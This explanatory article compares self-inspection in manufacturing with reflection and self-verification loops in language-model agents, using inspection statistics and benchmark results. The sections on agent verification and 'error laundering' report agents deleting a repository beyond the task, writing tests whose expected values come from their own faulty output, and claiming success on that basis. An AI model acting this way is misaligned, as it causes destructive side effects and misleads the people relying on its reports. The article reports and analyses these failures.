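# When self-checking works and why it fails, in quality management and in language-model agents

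## What self-checking means in a factory and in a language-model agent

Self-checking means inspecting one's own work before passing it on, as a machinist does when she measures a shaft before sending it down the line. Since about 2023, developers have been asking language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check their own answers. The practice matters most for agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent works through a task over many steps, often with nobody watching. Catching its own errors saves a person the trouble, but it passes on any errors it misses with an assurance that it checked the work.

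### Inspecting the product, controlling the process

Factories traditionally secured quality by inspecting finished goods. An inspector compares each article, or a sample from each lot, with a specification and accepts or rejects the article or lot. The current international vocabulary, ISO 9000:2015 (reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Inspection*), defines inspection as determining conformity to specified requirements. But inspection finds a bad article only after the factory has paid to make it, and sorting the output does not fix the machine that produced it.

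Walter Shewhart, working at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s, developed a different approach, which was to watch the process itself and step in before it produced bad goods. To do that, he had to account for the variation in every process. A machine that fills cereal boxes to 500 grams will put slightly more in some and slightly less in others, for many small reasons that nobody could untangle. This ordinary scatter of a stable process is called common-cause variation. If a part breaks and every box suddenly comes out 40 grams heavy, the variation has an identifiable cause outside that scatter, and Shewhart's successors call it special-cause variation. An engineer can find the broken part and replace it, but the ordinary scatter will shrink only if someone improves the process as a whole. Shewhart's control chart is a tool for distinguishing the two kinds of variation.

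Language models have scatter too. A model asked the same question twice can give one right answer and one wrong one, even if no fault has occurred in between.

A self-check is a form of inspection, but the 1994 vocabulary ISO 8402 gives "self-inspection" a separate entry directly after "inspection", in the edition that Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Quality management and quality assurance* (1994) reprints. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Production quality methods and tools*, a French engineering reference, the term in ISO 8402 refers to a control that a person exercises over the result of his or her own work, under rules "formally defined in quality assurance or quality management provisions". An informal glance over a part would therefore not count as self-inspection.

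Factories had several reasons for wanting workers to check their own work. Techniques de l'Ingénieur mentions cutting defects at each workstation and enriching the job by making operators the judges of their own work. Critics of independent inspection also complained that the worker and the inspector each assumed the other would find the errors. O'Reilly's *Perceptions of ISO 9000 and its derivatives* points out that ISO 9000 does not prohibit workers from inspecting their own work, although many firms believed the standards required an independent inspector.

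Any check, whoever does it, can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a faulty item, which is a miss, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. Suppose a workshop makes 1,000 parts, of which 50 are faulty, and the check passes 10 of the faulty parts and rejects 19 of the 950 sound ones. The miss rate is 10 in 50, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 19 in 950, or 2%. The customer cares about the share of passed parts that are faulty, which here is 10 in 941, or about 1%. That share would rise if the workshop made more faulty parts, even with the same checker.

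### One pass of a reflection loop

A reflection loop is a cycle in which a language model produces an answer, criticises it and revises it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early work, divides the loop into a model that produces the first output, a critic that gives feedback on it, and a refiner that repairs it. It compares these to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. The same model can fill all three roles under different instructions, so that it criticises and repairs its own output.

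*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made this arrangement popular. One of its examples shows a whole pass on the task of writing a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N.

1. **Draft.** The model writes a loop that starts from zero and adds each number in turn. The function is correct.
2. **Critique.** The program sends the task and the draft back to the same model with a request for feedback. The model answers that the code is slow, because it uses brute force, and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2.
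3. **Revision.** The program sends the task, the draft and the feedback to the model once more, and the model returns a one-line function that uses the formula.

The program then asks for feedback on the new version and repeats the cycle until the feedback contains a stop signal or the program reaches a limit, which was four rounds in these experiments. Each revision request also includes the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The method consists of three prompts and a stopping rule, with no extra training.

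The draft in this example could also be wrong. In Python, `range(n)` stops at n−1, so a function that uses it to add the numbers from 1 to n returns 10 for n = 5 instead of 15. The model might notice the mistake on rereading. If it has only the task and its own earlier answer to go on, the revision is intrinsic self-correction. Alternatively, the program could run the function on 5, compare the result with a 15 that the user supplied, and give the model the mismatch. The mismatch is outside feedback, which means information about the answer that the model did not generate itself. Outside feedback includes test results, compiler error messages and documents from a search.

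Early results showed how much this difference matters. Madaan and colleagues tried their loop on seven tasks, and it helped on six, sometimes by a wide margin. Judges preferred GPT-4's dialogue replies 74.6% of the time with the loop and 25.4% without it. On grade-school mathematics, the one task where each answer is either right or wrong, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 didn't improve. The loop did so little there because, in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

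*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other founding paper, relies more on that outside signal. Its agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model then writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which it keeps for the next try. For programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests (small programs that call the function and check the result against an expected value), and the computer runs them. GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, with this method and 80% without it.

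They also tested the parts of the loop separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the model could not detect when its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Adding tests without written reflection left the score at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. The exact sizes of these differences are unreliable, since eight percentage points represent four problems.

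Self-written tests combine the two kinds of feedback. The computer runs the code and detects crashes regardless of the model's judgment, but the model supplies the expected values. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop also did slightly worse on MBPP than GPT-4 on its own.

### How agents and reasoning models check their work now

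By 2026 checking had become a standard part of agent design. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of agent designs, lists reflection beside planning as a basic component. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a verification loop as Claude repeatedly checking its work and trying to fix it. In the product's documentation, Anthropic advises users to supply a check that the agent can run, such as a test suite or a screenshot to compare, and warns that otherwise "looks done" is the agent's only signal for stopping. Users can enforce the check with a script that blocks the agent from finishing until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks.

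*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose software contains no hand-written code. OpenAI's agent, Codex, reviews its own changes, gets reviews from other agents and revises its work until they all approve. People may review the result but don't have to.

Coding agents seldom check their work without being told to. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied seven recent coding models and found that agents made a recognisable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited a file, before editing again or finishing. A standing instruction to run the work and inspect the output raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but it did not help in every case. One model, following the instruction, reread a requirement it had overlooked and passed. Another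 deleted a repository to set up one more test, could not properly restore it, and failed a task that it had passed without the instruction.

Reasoning models also check their work as they produce it. They write out a long chain of working before they answer, with many phrases like "wait" and "let me verify". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early and influential reasoning model, says that self-verification and reflection appeared without being directly taught during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct final answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model already produced such phrases before this training. They became more frequent afterwards, but did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

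In the eight models that *First Try Matters* (2025) covers, more than 90% of reflections confirmed the first answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that two models ran after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ, a model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. All these models are more than a year old and newer ones may well do better, but the results are a good reason not to treat the word "wait" as evidence of a check.

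### Error laundering

An agent might test the faulty function from earlier, which returns 10 where it should return 15, by running it and copying the output into the test as the expected value. The test now checks that the sum of 1 to 5 is 10, so the function passes and the agent reports that all tests pass. A colleague who would have looked over untested code uses this code without looking, and is worse off than with no test. This is error laundering, in which a wrong result passes a weak check and people then trust it as verified.

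*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) warns against this mistake in a prompt that makes the agent act as a hostile reviewer of its own patch. The prompt describes taking the expected answer from the current code as the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review.

*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents add features to the same software in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new feature. That figure fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed and the agent was building on defective code. Some drop is expected, because more of the work reaching the check is bad. A comparison within the same task and stage is stronger evidence against the self-tests. Work that passed the agent's last self-test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for work that failed it. A pass on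 the self-test therefore gave almost no information about whether the work was correct.

The problem remains even when the agent uses tests that somebody else wrote. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines 300 requests that coding agents failed to fulfil. The agents had run tests in nearly all of them, and in about 61% the last run passed and the agent then claimed success. In half of those cases, the passing run was the project's own test suite. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail after a passing run.

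### What carries over from the factory

Findings about human inspectors can inform the design of a reflection loop only if both situations have a stated criterion and measurable error rates. A machinist has a drawing with a tolerance, and a coding agent may have a specification and tests, but a model told to "improve this essay" has no criterion for what counts as a miss. Measuring error rates requires knowing, from a source other than the checker, which items in a sample are actually defective. Coding benchmarks use hidden tests for this.

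The third similarity is a weakness called dependence, the degree to which a maker's error makes the checker's error more likely. A worker who misread the drawing while cutting a part may misread it the same way while measuring, so the measurement confirms the mistake. There is good reason to expect the same in models. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to recover from failures, observes that when the model that failed also writes the critique, the critique rarely contradicts a tool result that is wrong but well formed. The paper makes this observation about earlier methods and doesn't quantify it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measures something close to this. In 72% of failed runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

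The comparison is loose in other respects. Shewhart's methods suit a process that makes the same thing repeatedly, whereas an agent may repair a date parser and then redesign a database. Software engineers raised this objection to statistical process control long before there were agents. Because the tasks vary, a miss rate measured on one kind of task may be a poor guide to the next. The argument about enriching the operator's job also has no obvious counterpart for agents.

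Unlike a factory worker, a model can also attempt the same task many times at little cost, with no memory of the earlier attempts. It can then inspect its work without remembering how it made it, which a person who has just spent three hours on a drawing cannot do. Anthropic recommends running the final check in a fresh context, meaning a new session that contains the work but not the reasoning behind it, so that the assumptions that produced the code don't bias the check. But the new session still runs the same model, and if it misunderstood the specification the first time, it may well do so again.

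## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

A fresh session of the same model may repeat the first session's misunderstanding, but a developer can measure how often it does. Factories test inspectors by having them judge items whose condition is already known. Developers can test a language model the same way, and should do so before relying on its checks.

### Planting known faults

Airports test their screeners this way throughout the day. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it is told immediately that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard have to retrain, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

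To test the checker in a reflection loop, a developer can collect answers that she knows are correct and add errors to some of them, using the kinds of errors that models make. She might make a range stop one short, or leave out a condition that the specification requires. She also needs to include the unaltered answers, because a checker that rejects everything will catch every planted error, and she can only detect this by seeing whether it rejects correct answers too. The checker's instructions shouldn't reveal how many errors there are.

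She then counts misses and false alarms separately. She also runs the whole set again, because one pass can't distinguish a checker that always misses a certain fault from one that misses it half the time, and repeating the check helps only in the second case. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), a set of slides on inspection in US nuclear weapons plants, concludes from decades of earlier research that no defect is caught by every inspector and that the same inspector's results change over time. A model's verdicts also vary between runs.

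The choice of faults also affects the result. In early data from the nuclear weapons study, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others. A developer who plants mostly off-by-one errors will learn little about how well her checker catches a misread specification. Mistakes saved from the model's earlier work are better test faults than ones she invents, if someone has confirmed them.

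A checker can also get a perfect score on a small test by luck. If it misses 9.5% of faults on average, it still has about a 5% chance of catching all 30 planted faults in a test.

### Juran's formula and the Sandia experiment

Joseph Juran, one of the founders of modern quality management, proposed a formula for an inspector's accuracy, which Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* reproduces:

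accuracy = (d − k) / (d − k + b)

Here d is the number of items the inspector rejects as defective, k is the number of those that were actually good, and b is the number of defects the inspector missed, as determined by a second inspection. The formula therefore gives the share of real defects that the inspector found. Juran put the accuracy of inspecting every item at about 87%.

Juran's formula measures misses but not false alarms, because k is included only to be subtracted. An inspector who rejects all of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, has d = 1,000, k = 950 and b = 0, which makes her 100% accurate by this formula.

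An experiment by Judi See at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, shows how much this can leave out. She recruited 82 inspectors from US nuclear weapons sites who routinely did visual inspection in their jobs. They examined foil tabs, small parts used in components critical to both detonation and safety, for eight kinds of defect, including creases, tears and fingerprints. The inspectors first trained until they reached 90% accuracy. Each then judged 140 tabs, taking about a minute per tab on average, and rated their confidence in each decision.

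The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective tabs, not much better than the industry average of 80%, according to See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. But they also rejected 35% of the good ones, which is unusual. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate in inspection and says that misses tend to be much more frequent than false alarms. The tabs were parts for nuclear weapons, so the inspectors presumably preferred scrapping a good one to passing a bad one.

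Suppose a checker with these error rates inspects 1,000 items, of which 5% are faulty. On average, it rejects 42.5 of the 50 faulty items and misses 7.5. It also rejects 332.5 of the 950 sound items, so only about 11% of the 375 rejected items are faulty. Juran's formula gives 42.5 / 50, or 85%, and would give the same result if the checker had never rejected a sound item.

Only 1.2% of the items that pass the check are faulty, compared with 5% before it. But in a reflection loop, each rejection triggers a revision, and with these numbers about eight in nine revisions would be to work that needed none. The harm would depend on the corruption rate, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong.

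See's study also tested whether a second inspector could improve accuracy by rechecking only the items that the first was unsure about. The last 40 of the 140 tabs were ones that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. The finished study found this method neither effective nor efficient, although the 2014 slides, written before all the data were in, had suggested that it might improve accuracy. The method depends on people knowing when they are unsure, and the second inspector never sees a fault that the first passed with confidence. Developers who plan to recheck only the answers that a model marks as uncertain should test whether the model is wrong more often when it is less confident.

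Inspecting everything repeatedly is the more expensive alternative. A Lean Journey gives the usual calculation. If each inspection catches 85% of defects, the chance that at least one of three catches a given defect is 1 − (1 − 0.85)³, or 99.7%. This assumes that the inspections are independent, but a defect missed once is often more likely than others to be missed again. Embrey's doctoral thesis, *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (1976), cites a case in which inspectors of ball bearings found 63% of the defects in the first round and a further 16% in the second. If the rounds had been independent, the second should have found another 23%.

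The calculation also leaves out false alarms, as Juran's formula does. At the Sandia rates, scrapping every part that any of three independent inspections rejects would discard 73% of the sound parts.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of all items that the checker judges correctly is a more obvious measure, but it is misleading in a different way. If 5% of items are faulty, a checker that passes every item without inspecting it is right 95% of the time.

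Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items on which the verdict and the truth match. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share that would match if the checker rejected the same number of items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

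At the Sandia rates, with 5% of items faulty, the checker correctly judges 42.5 faulty and 617.5 sound items per 1,000, so p_o is 0.66. It rejects 37.5% of items and passes 62.5%. Random verdicts in those proportions would match the truth with probability 0.375 × 0.05 + 0.625 × 0.95 = 0.6125. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.6125) / (1 − 0.6125), or about 0.12.

The table compares this checker with three others on the same 1,000 items, including the workshop from the earlier example.

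| Checker | Accuracy by Juran's formula | False-alarm rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia rates | 85% | 35% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Workshop | 80% | 2% | 97% | 0.72 |
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0 |

The checker that rejects everything scores highest on Juran's formula, and the one that passes everything beats the Sandia inspectors on raw agreement. Kappa gives both useless checkers a zero, but it depends on how common faults are. If half the items were faulty instead of 5%, the Sandia error rates would produce a kappa of 0.50. Two kappas are comparable only if they come from similar mixtures of good and bad items, so anyone who reports kappa should also report the miss and false-alarm rates.

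The same formula measures a checker's consistency if its verdicts are compared with those from another run instead of with the correct verdicts. A low value means that the verdict depends heavily on luck. A high value is less informative, because a checker can make the same mistake every time. Two checkers may also disagree for reasons other than judgment, such as different equipment. Embrey describes two groups of inspectors who could not agree on how many defects a batch contained. Their microscopes had the same magnification, but one type could resolve finer detail.

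In the FeatureArc benchmark, coding agents' work was correct only five percentage points more often when it passed the agent's last self-test than when it failed. If passes and failures were equally common, the self-test would miss about 47% of the faulty work and reject about 48% of the sound work, with a kappa of 0.05.

### Inspectors miss more when faults are rare

So far the error rates have stayed fixed while the share of faulty items changed, but human inspectors' error rates change with that share. In 1968 the psychologist Douglas Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task, each with a different defect rate, and found that inspectors caught a smaller share of the defects when defects were rarer. A year later Fox and Haslegrave studied people inspecting screws in a factory. When the screws lay still, the chance of catching a defect rose linearly with the defect rate. When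 the screws moved on a conveyor, the defect rate made no significant difference. Embrey suggests this may be because the speed of the belt mattered so much more.

There are two possible explanations. Inspectors might become worse at telling good items from bad, or they might become less willing to call anything bad. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two. If H is the share of faulty items that the checker rejects and F is the share of sound items that it rejects, then

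d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the checker distinguishes faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the checker needs before rejecting, and is negative for a checker that rejects readily. The Sandia rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. The workshop's rates give 2.9 and 0.6, so its inspector is both better at telling the parts apart and more reluctant to reject them.

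Baker and Schuck reanalysed Harris's data in 1975 and found no significant difference in d′ between the four groups. They concluded that Harris was wrong and that accuracy had not changed. Embrey thinks the two sides were measuring different things. The inspectors did catch a smaller share of the defects, probably because they had adjusted their criterion to how rarely defects appeared. He adds that Baker and Schuck never checked whether the data met the assumptions behind their version of d′.

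Later research mostly supports the criterion explanation. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% in an on-screen search task, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the change in sensitivity was small and could have been zero. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. The effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience offers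 little protection.

A test in which half the items are faulty will therefore overstate the share of faults an inspector catches at work, where one item in a hundred is faulty. Planting enough known faults to keep the inspector expecting them may help. Becker and colleagues tried this with students who searched for a letter T among misshapen Ls. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the share of Ts that the students found in the ordinary trials and left false alarms below 2.2%. When there were two kinds of target, detection of each kind improved more when the planted targets resembled it more often. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

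Giving inspectors feedback on their performance has also had mixed results. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift towards "absent", probably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. But *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* analysed ten months of records from a glass factory and found that the share of missed faults halved after inspectors began to get their results sooner. Their sensitivity improved, so the gain was not only a change of criterion. Other things at the factory may also have changed over those months.

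None of this shows that language models behave the same way. People adjust to the items they have just seen, but a model that checks each answer in a new session has no recent items to adjust to. A model that checks hundreds of answers in one session might drift, and a developer can test for that by having it check the same items in a single session and in separate ones. Even if a model's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its rejections will be false alarms as the work it checks gets better, because faults become rarer.

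### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

An inspector usually only has to accept or reject a part, but a model in a reflection loop has to notice that something is wrong, find where it is, and fix it. A single score for "self-correction" combines these three abilities, but how to improve a weak loop depends on which one is lacking.

In 2023 Gladys Tyen and colleagues argued that finding an error was harder for language models than correcting it. The models of the time were poor at identifying the first mistake in a piece of reasoning, even when the mistake was unambiguous. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, their answers improved. This suggested that developers should work on detecting errors and leave the model to correct them.

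In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models each solve 500 of the harder problems from a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems. The models made 346 errors in total. Li then asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct and, separately, asked it to check and correct them.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
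|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors and repaired about a quarter of them, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth but repaired more than a quarter. A model can repair more errors than it recognises because it may reach the right answer by working through the problem again, without identifying what was wrong with its first attempt.

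The hint was the model's own guess at where the error lay. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 in 30 to 8. The hints clearly harmed the other two. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because the models in that study received the true location, and a wrong location can lead a model to change a correct step. Li does not report how often the guesses were right, so location is the only one of the three abilities that the experiment doesn't measure directly.

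Li tested error detection only on wrong answers, so there is no false-alarm rate. GPT-3.5's 81.5% detection rate might reflect an ability to spot errors or a tendency to answer "incorrect" to most things. These would have very different effects in a loop that also handles right answers. Juran's formula also leaves out false alarms.

Li claims that stronger models are worse at repairing their own mistakes because the mistakes they still make are deeper. This is plausible, but the claim depends on 30 errors by one model, DeepSeek. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The evidence that its errors were deeper comes from labels the models gave to their own errors. All three models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the results don't show how well a current model would do. The design is still worth copying,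 with correct answers added and a human checking the error locations.

### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these measurements assume that someone knows which of the checker's judgments are correct. In Juran's formula the number of missed defects, b, comes from a second inspection, and the second inspector misses things too. In the Sandia example, 7.5 faulty items escaped. If the second inspection finds only six of them, the first inspector's accuracy appears to be 42.5 / 48.5, or about 88%, instead of 85%. If both inspectors overlook the same faults, the figure will be even higher.

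With language models, the mistake can easily go the other way and make the model look worse than it is. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics, with their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solution agreed with Astra's in every such case, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50.

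Some of the questions were also flawed. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible, and the researchers widened the marking key to accept the alternatives. Other disagreements with the key were real mistakes, as when Astra, without web access, rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

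Errors in the answer key distort the measured miss rate more as models improve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a checker catches 18 of those. Its true miss rate is 10%. Now suppose the key marks ten of the right answers as wrong. The checker correctly passes all ten, but each is counted as a miss, so the measured miss rate is 12 in 30, or 40%. If the model had given 500 wrong answers and the checker had still missed 10% of them, the same ten errors in the key would have raised the measured rate only to about 12%.

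The practical response is to have someone re-examine the items on which the checker and the key disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did. There should be few of these where the model is strong. This procedure misses items on which the key and the model are wrong in the same way. Such a coincidence is unlikely if the answers can't be guessed and the key and the model are independent. However, some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve the problems they contributed, so the key and the model may not be independent.

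## Working out whether revising the work helps or harms

Revising an answer after a check can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Whether the loop improves the answers overall depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right to begin with. A developer therefore can't tell whether the loop helps just from how often the checker misses faults and raises false alarms.

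### Corrections and corruptions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and then revises all its answers. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If c is 0.30 and γ is 0.05, the revision corrects 120 of the 400 wrong answers and corrupts 30 of the 600 right ones. The model finishes with 690 right answers, so its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.69.

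A stronger model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and revises at the same two rates. It corrects 30 of its 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of its 900 right ones, so its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885.

In general, if p is the accuracy before revision,

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

The first term is the share of all answers that the revision corrects, and the second is the share that it spoils. This is only bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of answers that someone marks before and after a revision. Revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, which means that

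c/γ = p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side grows quickly as the model improves. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, revision that spoils more than one in 19 right answers will therefore do harm even if it repairs every wrong answer.

Solving the same equation for p gives the break-even accuracy, c/(c + γ), which is 85.7% when c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05. Revision helps a model that starts below this accuracy and harms one that starts above it.

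The effect appears in real data from two of Meta's Llama models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 openly downloadable models revise their answers without outside feedback. In this table, the smaller Llama worked on grade-school math problems, and the larger one answered yes/no questions about a passage of text.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading |
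|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one was far less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. It still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. The smaller model gained accuracy, but the revision was probably making up for a poor first attempt, since a starting accuracy of 17.4% is very low for that model on grade-school mathematics.

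The formula also helps to interpret experiments that measured only one of the two rates. In Li's study, GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of its 168 wrong answers and had 332 right ones, so revision would have raised its accuracy if it spoiled fewer than 45 of those, or 13.6%. DeepSeek-Chat repaired five of its 30 wrong answers and had 470 right ones, so spoiling five of those, about 1%, would have cancelled the gain. Li did not test revision on the right answers, so the net effect is unknown for both models.

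To measure both rates, a developer has to mark the same answers before and after revision, by the same rule, and count the changes in each direction. The totals alone can be misleading. In Zhang's experiments, one model, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 right mathematics answers both before and after revision. The loop had kept practically every answer, so the second pass used computation without any benefit. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had a net loss of only four right answers, but it had corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31.

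The checker's own error rates affect both c and γ. If a loop revises only the answers that the checker rejects, then

c = (share of wrong answers rejected) × (share of those that revision repairs)

γ = (false-alarm rate) × (share of falsely rejected answers that revision spoils)

Suppose revision repairs half of the wrong answers it receives and spoils a fifth of the right ones. With a checker that has the Sandia inspectors' rates, rejecting 85% of faulty work and 35% of sound work, the loop corrects 42.5% of all wrong answers (c = 0.425) and spoils 7% of all right ones (γ = 0.07). It then raises accuracy only if the model starts below 86%. The workshop's checker catches slightly fewer faults, 80%, but rejects only 2% of sound work. This gives c = 0.40 and γ = 0.004, so the loop raises accuracy for models that start anywhere below 99%. For a model that is already good, reducing false alarms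 can matter much more than catching a few more faults.

### What happens after many rounds

Many loops revise more than once. If c and γ stay the same in every round, and depend only on whether the current answer is right, then the answers follow a two-state Markov chain. This is a process that moves between two states, here "right" and "wrong", with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. The accuracy after the next round is

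p_next = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

With rates of 0.30 and 0.05, a model that starts at 60% goes to 69%, then 75%, then 79%. A model that starts at 90% goes to 88.5%, then 87.5%, then 86.9%. Both are heading for the accuracy at which corrections and corruptions balance, which is the break-even accuracy of 85.7%. After t rounds, accuracy is

p_t = p* + (1 − c − γ)^t (p_0 − p*), where p* = c/(c + γ)

If the first round of revision harms the answers, further rounds will harm them more, at least while the two rates hold steady. If the first round helps, each later round helps less than the one before. Here c + γ = 0.35, so each round closes 35% of the remaining distance to the level where accuracy settles.

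Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve and tested it. They measured c, which they call the "critique score", and 1 − γ, the "confidence level", from a single round of revision, then used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several small open ones, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, reading and common sense. The predicted curves closely fitted the models' actual accuracy. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the model still reached about the same final accuracy.

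A developer can therefore measure one round on a sample and use the formula to estimate the limit before running five. But the estimate will probably fail on some tasks. In these experiments, the model was asked the same question again and saw only its latest answer. Many loops also show the model earlier drafts and criticisms, so two wrong answers with different histories may have different chances of being corrected.

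Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has 400 wrong answers, and each revision has a 60% chance of correcting an answer in one half and no chance in the other. The first round corrects 30% of the wrong answers. That leaves 80 that can be corrected and 200 that can't, so the correction rate in the second round falls to about 17%. An estimate based on the first round alone would be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues report that the rates stayed constant between rounds in their tests, but note that they did not test multi-step reasoning tasks or loops with outside feedback.

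*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models decided which of their answers to revise, they could not reliably recognise the correct ones and made them wrong over repeated rounds. The researchers also tried collecting nine verdicts per round and revising only if enough of them were "incorrect", with the threshold set at any, most or all. In most cases, revision still made more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

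### GPT-4 and the answer key

The best-known warning about self-correction is an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, reviewed each answer for mistakes, and then answered again using the review. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. The study also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of the models improved on any of the benchmarks.

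Some of the losses were much larger. On a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards a different option.

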